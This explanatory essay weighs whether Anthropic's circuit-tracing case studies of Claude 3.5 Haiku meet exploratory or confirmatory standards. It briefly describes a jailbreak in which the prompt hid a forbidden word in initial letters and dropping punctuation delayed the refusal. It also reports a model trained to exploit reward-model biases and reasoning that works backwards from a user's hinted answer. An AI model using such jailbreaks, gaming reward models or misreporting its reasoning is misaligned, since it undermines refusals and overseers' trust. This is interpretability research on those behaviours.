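# Should circuit tracing be judged as exploration or held to confirmatory standards?

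## How an attribution graph is made, and what exploring and confirming mean

Circuit tracing is a technique for working out how a large language model arrived at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside a neural network in terms people can follow. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Two months later, Anthropic released free software that lets anyone trace circuits in open models such as Gemma-2-2B (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

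An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output. A computer does most of the work, but people make decisions at several points, and much of the argument over circuit tracing is about those decisions.

### A readable stand-in for the model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within a position, using many artificial neurons. These neurons are hard to interpret because each one often serves many unrelated functions. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many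 of them.

Circuit tracing replaces the neurons with features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "capital" or the state of Texas. They come from a separate network, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which the researchers train to imitate the MLP layers. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and at all later ones. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output. Then

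$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes down the squared gap between the reconstruction and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on feature activity. The researchers choose the weight of that penalty, and Ameisen and colleagues aimed for a level of activity that preliminary work had shown to give interpretable results in their graph viewer. So a preference for legible pictures enters before anyone has picked a prompt. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

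The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers replaced by the CLT. It is a rough copy, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back, at each layer, exactly the amount the CLT missed. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (which positions the model takes information from, and how strongly) at their values in the original model on that prompt.

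The patched version is built to give exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two reach that output in the same way. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same causal steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee it and have to check it afterwards.

Freezing attention also limits the graph, which records what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked to choose from three options for the year World War II ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

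### The graph for one prompt

Someone now chooses a prompt and an output token to explain. The software draws an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ carries the direct effect of one on the other. For a source feature this is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

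that is, the source's activation times the weight connecting the two. Because the attention patterns are frozen (and a normalisation step with them), these effects are linear, and the total input to any feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. No approximation enters at this step, so long as one remembers that the graph describes the stand-in.

Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales them so that each node's inputs sum to one, which gives a matrix $A$. It then adds up every node's influence on the output along paths of every length, using $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary";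 they set the thresholds by hand to keep important paths and a graph small enough to read. On one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27.

A researcher then labels the surviving features by looking at the texts that activate each one and the output tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong even in easy cases. In arithmetic, where one can check every feature against every possible sum, the team found that it had mislabelled several. It had labelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as "the sum ends in 5", based on what usually came next in the text.

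After labelling the features, the researcher takes those that seem to have the same function, often many in one graph, and merges them by hand into supernodes, which are the boxes in the published diagrams. The developers describe this process as "inherently somewhat subjective", and they group features by whichever shared trait matters for their claim about the mechanism. This is sensible if the aim is a clear picture, but it means the picture is not independent of the claim.

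Later attempts to automate the grouping suggest how much it can vary without being clearly wrong. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) used a Gemma-2-2B graph of 1,182 features for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A public human annotation for the same prompt puts 21 features into five supernodes, while their rule-based pipeline put 458 into eight. *ADAG* (2026) automatically split a different model's graph for the Dallas question, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, into more than forty clusters, many of which hardly affected the output.

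The last step is the intervention, the only one performed on the original model. The experimenter changes the activation of a feature or a supernode and observes the effect on other features and on the output. This requires two more decisions. The first is the range of layers in which to apply the change, because a CLT feature writes to many layers. The developers typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. The second is the multiplier, where 0 switches a feature off, −1 reverses it and +2 doubles it. Switching features off often did not change the output meaningfully, so the developers used negative multipliers. They call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

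Suppose the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting some word. With attention frozen, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, because the experiment re-measures the same linear connection from which the software computed the edge between them. The informative result is whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely.

### The Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku completes it with "Austin" (98% probability). A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

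The researchers computed the graph, labelled its features and grouped related ones into six supernodes, named "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some features in the "capital" supernode respond to the word itself, and others respond to the idea in several languages, including Chinese and Turkish. The "Texas" supernode contains features for various Texan contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" supernode activates on landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers put it there because the token it promotes most strongly is "Austin".

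The graph contains the two-step path between these groups. The "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent "state", activate "Texas", while "capital" activates "say a capital" in parallel. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". But another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". So the answer to the either-or question was that the graph has both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

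All of this describes the stand-in, so the team tested the original model by inhibiting groups one at a time, at a multiplier of −2. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with something that was not a capital. Not every effect was large. In one of the five inhibition experiments plotted in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, "Austin" was still at 91%.

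The more striking test replaces Texas with another state. If the answer passes through a Texas step, this should change the capital. The researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found its "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features (with a multiplier of −2) and switched on the "California" ones (+2). Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Georgia features gave "Atlanta" at 78%. Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire gave Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople, though these needed a multiplier of +8.

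The swap is good evidence that, on this prompt, the original model contains something that works like a slot for the state, and that what fills the slot can determine the answer. The swap could easily have failed, and its effect was measured in the model's actual output, which Lindsey and colleagues rightly treat as the most important check. It provides much less evidence about the shortcut. Forcing "Texas" to minus two times its normal value and "California" to twice its own shows that the two-step path can override everything else when pushed hard. It doesn't show what share of the original 98% came through Texas and what share came straight from Dallas. The experiment also covers only one sentence, so it doesn't establish whether Haiku handles other cities in the same way.

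### Exploratory and confirmatory research

In exploratory research, researchers look for patterns, produce hypotheses, and choose their analyses while looking at the data. In confirmatory research, they test a hypothesis on fresh data, having fixed the hypothesis, the analysis and the criterion for failure in advance. Both are respectable, but presenting exploratory research as confirmatory causes problems.

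The reason is what methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices open to an analyst, each of which can change the result. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an analyst can run it in 20 independent ways, the chance that at least one version raises a false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Even an honest analyst can be misled this way by trying versions until something looks right. Circuit tracing is open to the same kind of bias, though the arithmetic doesn't carry over directly because the choices are far from independent and the case studies don't report false-alarm rates. If you try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect, the effect you report will tend to be larger than the one you would have found at a layer chosen beforehand.

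The standard remedy is preregistration, a dated public record of the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule, made before anyone sees the data. It also guards against hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing), which means presenting as a prediction an idea that the researcher formed only on seeing the outcome. In the Dallas case, a researcher would be HARKing if they suppressed "Dallas", saw Albany and Sacramento come up, and then wrote that the theory had predicted a fallback to the capitals of other large states. The graph gives grounds to expect some capital, since "say a capital" stays active, but not those two in particular.

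The study by Lindsey and colleagues is neither confirmatory nor purely exploratory. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and they reasoned from the graph to the swap before reporting the result. But they also state that they "did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison". The table compares their study with a confirmatory study of the same idea. The confirmatory study, in the second column, is hypothetical, and its numbers are included only to make the design concrete.

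| Decision | Dallas study as published | Confirmatory version |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Two steps or a shortcut? The graph suggests the answer | "Swapping the state features changes the answer to the new state's capital", on record before the first graph |
| Prompts | One main prompt, plus five others that supply features for the swaps | One new city for each of the 50 states, none of them used while setting up the method |
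| Pruning | Threshold chosen by hand for readability | One threshold for all graphs, on record |
| Labels and groups | Made by hand, before the interventions | Made by a written rule, or by annotators who never see the intervention results |
| Layer and strength | Strength differs between swaps (+2 or +8) | One layer range and one multiplier, tuned on practice prompts and then left alone |
| Comparison | The model without intervention | The same, plus swaps of equally many random features from the same layers |
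| Verdict | Researchers judge whether the effects make sense | At least 70% of swaps succeed and under 5% of random ones do; otherwise the hypothesis fails |

The last row matters most. Lindsey and colleagues call the effects of their inhibition experiments on the model's predictions "semantically reasonable". The effects are reasonable, but nobody had written down beforehand what an unreasonable effect would be, so a reader can't tell how many other outcomes would have been described the same way.

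Parts of the confirmatory design already exist. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built 100 two-step capital questions for Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and had a language model group the features into supernodes. It found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the pipeline missed the right features although they were in the graph, and in the third they were absent. The team then used the same two multipliers throughout. Suppressing the middle step with a multiplier of 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it with a multiplier of +2 raised it. This is much closer to a confirmatory test than tracing one hand-picked sentence, because the paper reports how many questions were tried and where the method failed. Yet Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing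 as a tool for generating hypotheses. They also varied the pruning threshold between their experiments, with about 585 features per graph at 0.7 and only 40 to 80 at 0.4.

Birardi and Paulo added the random comparison. They took graphs for the other 49 states and tried to redirect each answer to Austin. This worked for 40 states with their automatic groups, for 38 with the human-made groups on the Dallas side, and for none with random features matched for number and layer. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the automatic method succeeded 72.8% of the time. That figure is a best case, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of feature groups worked, and the software searched for a better strength when the default failed. An experimenter who had to commit to one combination and one strength beforehand would succeed less often. The comparison with random features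 is still sound, because they had the benefit of the same search.

The Dallas finding, or at least its counterpart in a much smaller model, holds up rather well when tested at scale. But it is about as favourable a case as one could pick, because the question has a known middle step, a single correct answer, and ready-made variations across fifty states. Nobody has an equivalent list for a model's reasons for refusing a request or hiding a goal, and those are the cases that bear on safety.

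The developers of circuit tracing argue that neural networks contain mechanisms nobody would think to look for, and that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step. They therefore think the method should be judged, like a microscope, by what it lets people discover. Critics reply that findings offered as hypotheses are soon repeated as facts about how models think. They also argue that evidence that "does not survive defensible analytic variation", to quote the subtitle of *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), should not be used in a safety decision until it has passed a test it could have failed.

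## The authors' case studies and the standard they set for them

Lindsey and colleagues published ten case studies. Nine are about Claude 3.5 Haiku and cover two-step questions like the Dallas one, rhyming poems, antonyms in three languages, addition, medical diagnosis, made-up answers, refusals, one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) and written reasoning that misdescribes the computation behind it. The tenth is about a model that another Anthropic team had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The nearest equivalent in an established field is probably the medical case report, which describes one patient in detail. A good case report shows that something can happen, but not how often it does.

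The researchers estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit the figure is hard to make precise. They published cases from that quarter, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" because their tools can detect only some kinds of mechanism. Even in these cases, they write, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say they can't guarantee it.

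The comparison with biology starts from the idea that training, like evolution, is a simple process with intricate results. The paper likens features to cells but cautions in a footnote against taking this too literally, since the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. According to Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, Josh Batson, the paper's corresponding author, told MIT Technology Review that this is "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike maths or physics.

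The microscope comparison also supports Lindsey and colleagues' view of how interpretability work should be judged. They call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers are still looking for the right basic concepts. In such a field, a strict test may precisely measure the wrong thing. They therefore want descriptive work now, a position Anthropic's interpretability team had already defended in a 2024 essay on qualitative research. Although they refer readers to the companion methods paper for systematic evaluation, they think qualitative investigation is the best way to judge a method's value. But a microscope deserves credit only for real discoveries, so their standard still requires someone to check which discoveries are real.

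### Why start without a hypothesis?

The usual alternative to circuit tracing is to guess a mechanism and then look for it. A researcher who suspects that a model represents "Texas" while answering the Dallas question can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect that information in the model's internal activations. Lindsey and colleagues accept that such tools may be enough once somebody has the right hypothesis. But they think finding that hypothesis is the hard part, and they expect it to get harder as models become more capable. Even when the broad idea is easy to guess, the details may not be.

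They also argue that attribution graphs speed up the search for hypotheses. If a researcher needs twenty guesses and each takes a week to check, the search takes twenty weeks. With attribution graphs, most of the effort comes at the start, in training the replacement model and building the software. After that, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear in one to two hours, although validation can take longer. These times are for graphs that work. If a failed graph takes as long as a successful one, a success rate of one in four means four to eight hours per usable picture. That is still very quick for research, but a lab working at this speed can also produce hypotheses faster than it tests them.

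The jailbreak case illustrates what the authors have in mind. The prompt hid a forbidden word in the initial letters of other words. Haiku spelled the word out, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence. The graph linked the refusal partly to features that respond to the beginning of a sentence, which suggested that asking for no punctuation would delay it. The authors tried this, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. Anyone with access to the model could run that test without knowing what a feature is, and it could easily have failed. But the authors printed one exchange and no success rates, so it's unclear how large the effect was.

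The same case also shows how incomplete a graph can be. When the team switched off the new-sentence features with attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly, without the "However" that had introduced its refusal. When they let attention change, Haiku kept complying. The researchers learned from the intervention that the important part of the mechanism ran through attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

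At least one of the ten cases began with a hypothesis. In that case, the researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8, and the graph indicated that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find, and that the exercise doesn't simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for. This limitation matters because the main reason for working bottom-up is to handle cases where researchers can't guess what they will find.

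### The safeguards

The team fixed its labels and supernodes before the interventions, so nobody could rename a feature to fit the result of suppressing it. The team also tried to run validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study, which makes it harder to quietly drop a case that failed validation. These are sensible precautions, and many exploratory studies take fewer. However, they don't correct for the earlier selection, when the researchers kept the prompts whose graphs they could read.

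The case studies also leave open what would count as a failure. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. The graphs suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is on by default and that features for familiar people switch it off. Some interventions went as predicted. When the team activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, and the team generally had to push features well above their normal activity to get interesting effects.

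The authors report these results openly and infer, very likely correctly, that they have found only part of the mechanism. But if incompleteness can explain any failed intervention, no failure can count against the proposed circuit, only against its completeness. A decision rule would have to specify in advance which failures are compatible with the hypothesis.

The authors admit that they preregistered nothing and ran no blinded comparison when they address a fairly narrow question, whether the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. Their "subjective answer is yes". They could have checked this with little effort. Before drawing each graph, they could have asked a few colleagues to write down how they expected the model to solve the prompt, and then had someone else compare the guesses with the findings. That would have measured the method's main selling point, its ability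 to reveal unexpected mechanisms, without settling any deeper questions about what a feature is.

### The rabbit poem

Of the case studies, the poetry study is where the authors record most clearly that they expected a different result. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could improvise such a line, writing sensibly until it reached the last word and then picking one that fits both the meaning and the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues initially expected to find this, with rhyme features and meaning features combining at the end of the line to promote "rabbit".

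When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features active on the "it" of "grab it" fed features for rhyming with that sound. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features promoted that word at the end of the line. It looked as if the model had picked possible endings first and written the line to fit.

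The team tested this idea in several ways:

- **Changing the ending.** They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, and the line ended in "habit" instead. Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of the methods paper and a co-author of this one, described the next step in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*. With both words suppressed, Haiku came up with "crabbit".
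- **Changing the place.** They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, at one token position after another. This affected the final word only when they did it at the newline.
- **Looking at the middle of the line.** A graph for the word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to something that led up to "habit".
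- **Rewriting the line.** They repeated the interventions and let Haiku write the whole second line again, with 500 samples per experiment. It restructured the line to reach the new ending.
- **Trying other poems.** They injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases.

The test of position is the most convincing of these. The effect appeared only at the token the graph had pointed to, whereas you might expect a hard enough push towards "green" to make the model say "green" more often wherever you applied it. Together with the changes in the middle of the line, this is strong evidence that Haiku had settled on a likely ending for this couplet before starting the line. The authors call this planning because the model holds more than one candidate and favouring one of them changes what it writes, though one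 can accept the result and still dispute the term.

The 70% figure is easier to misread. Since 70% of 25 poems isn't a whole number, it presumably refers to 35 of 50 injections, two per poem. If the injections were independent, which they aren't quite, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%. The scoring is also a little unclear, because the stated criterion was that the line ends in the injected word, but one of the "rabbit" lines printed among the successes ends in "hare".

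More importantly, the figure doesn't measure how often Haiku plans. One of the 25 poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and Haiku's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. So the experiment shows that features at the newline can control the ending in most poems, even when the result doesn't rhyme, but not that Haiku uses them this way without an injection.

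The researchers report in a footnote that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but they don't say how many poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the CLT may have failed to capture the features, or Haiku may not always plan. Haiku might plan every rhyme if the first explanation is right, but it improvises much of the time if the second is. Other researchers have since tested rhyme planning in other models.

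### Existence, prevalence and general claims

"Haiku chose a likely ending for the carrot couplet before writing the line" is a claim about existence, and one well-tested case can establish it. "Haiku does this in about half of its poems" is a claim about prevalence. To support it, researchers need a defined set of poems, ideally a random sample, and a count that includes the failures. "Haiku plans ahead" is a claim about the model as a whole, which requires evidence from many kinds of task and some account of when the model doesn't plan.

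Lindsey and colleagues promise existence proofs, but they make claims of all three kinds. They write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps without writing them down. A little later, they describe its internal computations in general as highly abstract. They are more careful about planning, saying that the model shows "signs" of it.

| Claim about the model | Kind | Evidence in the study | Can the design support it? |
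|---|---|---|---|
| It answered the Dallas question partly by way of Texas | Existence | Graph, inhibition and swaps on one prompt | Yes |
| It "routinely" reasons in several unwritten steps | Prevalence | Cases chosen because their graphs were readable | No |
| It prepared the "rabbit" ending in advance | Existence | Graph and several kinds of intervention | Yes |
| It "often" prepares line endings in advance | Prevalence | Features found in about half of an unstated number of poems | Only as a rough estimate |
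| Several mechanisms work in parallel on almost every prompt | Prevalence | The team's experience with the prompts it investigated | As an impression of those prompts |
| Its middle layers share many features across languages | Prevalence | Overlap measured on translated paragraphs, with a baseline | Yes, for which features are active |
| It is sceptical of user requests by default | Whole model | Graphs for a few questions about people | No, though it is a good hypothesis |
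| Its computations are highly abstract and general | Whole model | Selected cases, plus the language measurements | No |

The problem with "routinely" is more than a small sample. Suppose that a share $p$ of all prompts involves a tidy chain of steps. Let $r_1$ be the chance that a graph is readable when there is such a chain, and $r_0$ the chance when there isn't. Among the readable graphs, the share with a chain is

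$$\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $p$ is 20%, $r_1$ is 65% and $r_0$ is 15%. Then a quarter of all graphs are readable, which matches the authors' estimate, and 52% of those contain a chain. A mechanism present in one prompt out of five would seem to be present in half of them. The bias could also run the other way for mechanisms that the CLT captures badly. But readable graphs probably do favour computations with intermediate steps that people can name, and no number of additional successful case studies would correct for that.

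The language study shows what a better design looks like. The team asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with French and Chinese translations by Claude, and compared the sets of features active on two versions of the same text, $F_1$ and $F_2$, using the overlap

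$$\frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

As a baseline, they computed the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. This is a proper measurement of prevalence, because it covers a whole dataset whether or not anyone can read the graphs. But it measures activity, and a feature can be active without contributing much to the answer. In the "small" example, only 10 of the 27 features survived pruning in all three graphs.

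The same gap appears in the study of the model with a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. With no exceptions in 100, the true rate for similar dialogues is very likely above 97%. They conclude that the model is "thinking" about the biases all the time when it acts as an assistant. Yet when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, one of the behaviours it had learned, the path from the bias features to the answer was weak, and stronger paths bypassed them. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to vegetables. So the feature is almost always active when the model acts as an assistant, but how much it affects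 the answer varies.

The authors would probably reply that they had said most of this themselves. They put the warning about existence proofs near the start of the paper and caution against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits. In the interview with Latent Space, Ameisen agreed that it is easy to imagine "fooling yourself" when labelling features, and said the interventions were the check on this. He also distinguished explaining one prompt from explaining a model in general, comparing this to the difference between knowing why a car stalled on a particular hill and knowing how a combustion engine works.

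He was less cautious about planning. Before the study, he said, the team "had no idea it was planning", whereas "now we definitely know" that language models don't consider only the next token when they choose it. The remark is fair as a rebuttal to the claim that language models never look ahead, because a single sound counterexample refutes that claim, and the rabbit poem is a good one. But listeners can just as easily take it to mean that models generally plan what they write, and a study of couplets in one model doesn't establish that.

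On a podcast, Ameisen also offered $100 to anyone who could show that a fine-tuned model works backwards from a hint, as Haiku did with the cosine, while its base model does not. He expected the same to hold for planning in poems. The bet was casual, but he specified a result that would prove him wrong, and nobody has done that for the claim "routinely".

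## What other sciences suggest about early rigour

People who want room for exploration in circuit tracing cite the history of the microscope, and people who want stricter tests cite fields whose exciting early results did not hold up. Researchers in other fields also had to decide how strict to be, and how early. Enough time has passed to see how some of those decisions turned out, though no analogy can show that a particular circuit is real.

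### Looking before measuring

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 essay from Anthropic's interpretability team, makes the clearest case for exploration. Olah and Jermyn argue that sciences usually begin with observation and add measurement later. Microscopists saw cells long before doctors counted white blood cells. Chemists knew about spectral lines, the sharp bands in the light an element gives off, before Niels Bohr used them to work out how electrons orbit. Most researchers train in mature fields, where everyone knows what to measure. Olah and Jermyn worry that this gives them the wrong instincts for interpretability, where it isn't yet settled whether "feature" is a useful concept.

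They mainly criticise summary statistics, single numbers that stand for a large body of data. They say some papers define a metric, claim that it tracks a property of interest, and then measure it very carefully. Error bars don't help if the metric tracks something else. When they tried a new way of training sparse features, the statistics looked promising, and only when they inspected the features did they realise the statistics were misleading.

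Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure" as a way to tell a real qualitative finding from an illusion. The signal is a pattern too intricate to be noise, which also can't have come from the instrument or anything else besides the object being studied. Their model case is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. They argue that such a pattern counts as a real finding even if somebody cherry-picked it, because Hooke would still have discovered cells if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and left them out.

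This is a good argument, and it explains why publishing only the readable quarter of the prompts doesn't by itself undermine a case like the rabbit poem. But it requires that the structure has no other source, which is hard to establish for attribution graphs. Olah and Jermyn themselves warn about saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a classifier. Some of these look richly structured mainly because they copy the structure of the picture. An attribution graph can get structure from the CLT's training, the pruning and the grouping by hand. It can also get structure from the prompt, since a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas will probably activate features for capitals, states and Dallas in any model that represents its input. So a tidy diagram is weak evidence, and the swap from Texas to California is much better, because a researcher's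 grouping can't by itself make the original model output "Sacramento".

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier defence of circuit research, describes three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that cells are the basic units of living things and that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block. The third, that cells form in the way crystals do, was "horribly wrong". Looking through a microscope had worked well for finding out what was there but badly for finding out how it came about. An attribution graph includes both kinds of claim, and its arrows, which represent what caused what, are more like the claim Schwann got wrong.

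### Can an edit prove a circuit wrong?

Olah and colleagues addressed this problem in their study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They called statements about its circuits "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit the weights.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. For example, the researchers generated images to excite the neurons, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated pictures to check that one detector stopped firing as the next began. They also built a substitute by setting its weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors worked. It behaved much like the original, which would be hard to achieve if the account were wrong.

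Circuit tracing is not quite as falsifiable as the work in *Zoom In*. That paper read its circuits off the network's own weights, so a failed prediction counted directly against the explanation. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so a failed prediction may mean only that the replacement matched the original poorly at that point. *Zoom In* also acknowledged that it gained falsifiability by limiting its scope. Statements about circuits cover much less than statements about what a model does overall, and the paper offered only the hope that enough small statements would add up.

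The work in *Zoom In* benefited from a quantitative habit of an older field, and this complicates the later essay's worry about imported standards. In the acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in their methods. They say Brian Wandell made their work much stronger by pressing them on tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus varies.

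### What an early test could spoil

Olah and colleagues also appeal to Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes pre-paradigmatic fields much like interpretability. But *Zoom In* notes that lacking a paradigm is an undesirable state in which researchers struggle to be productive. Kuhn's account helps to explain why interpretability lacks agreed standards, but it doesn't recommend doing without them.

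The stronger argument is that a premature test could commit researchers to measuring the wrong variables. Olah and Jermyn imagine a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would have missed nuclear physics. A rigorous test between the explanations then available could only have picked the best of the wrong answers. The rabbit poem is a smaller example. If Lindsey and colleagues had committed to measuring features at the end of the line, where they expected rhyme and meaning to meet, they would have had no reason to look at the newline.

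An early demand for numbers also favours topics that are easy to measure. Researchers who need a success rate will tend to study how a model recalls state capitals and avoid studying whether it has hidden goals. Olah and Jermyn add that familiar kinds of plots are easy to defend, because people will at least agree that you are doing science, even if the number is meaningless.

Strict tests also increase the time spent on each guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of twenty hunches is right, a quick look at each takes a day, and a strict test takes twenty days. Testing every hunch strictly would take 400 days. If quick looks at all twenty leave four worth testing, including the right one, the work takes 100 days. Running the strict tests after the quick looks saves 300 days, but the strict tests still take 80 of the remaining 100.

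Philosophers who defend exploratory research often expect more rigour from it than its reputation suggests. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) draw on Friedrich Steinle's 1997 work on exploratory experiments, in which researchers systematically vary conditions to find regularities, often before they have the right concepts. Feest and Devezer also discuss the statistician John Tukey, who published *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* in 1980. Tukey wanted analysts to examine their data thoroughly with graphs and plain numbers, and warned them not to mistake the patterns for laws of nature. He also seems to have wanted them to report baseline and negative patterns as well as surprises.

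Feest and Devezer think good exploration is a planned, systematic mapping of unknown territory, with its assumptions stated openly. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan and reliable equipment, and they object to the idea that almost any analysis is acceptable as long as its author labels it exploratory.

The Anthropic case studies partly meet this standard. Injecting "green" at one token position after another is the kind of systematic variation Steinle described. But a good exploratory study would also report where the researchers got stuck, such as the prompts whose graphs nobody could interpret. Critics could therefore ask for a fuller record of failures without asking for any confirmatory tests.

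### Psychology's warning

Many published findings in psychology did not recur when other teams repeated the experiments. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) argue in *The preregistration revolution* that researchers damage the credibility of their findings when they confuse prediction with "postdiction", or explaining an observation after making it. Scientists understand the difference in principle, but hindsight bias makes the two hard to keep separate in practice. Nosek and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means committing to an analysis plan before seeing the results.

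Hindsight bias affects the people interpreting results, so it applies to circuit tracing no matter how different a neural network is from a human subject. Once researchers have seen "rabbit" features at the newline, they can easily feel it was obvious that the model would plan ahead.

In *Arrested Theory Development*, Szollosi and Donkin (2021) blame psychology's replication problems on flexible theories, which researchers can adapt to explain anything, rather than on a failure to separate exploratory from confirmatory work. They think a good theory is hard to vary, and they want researchers to put more effort into criticising theories by argument.

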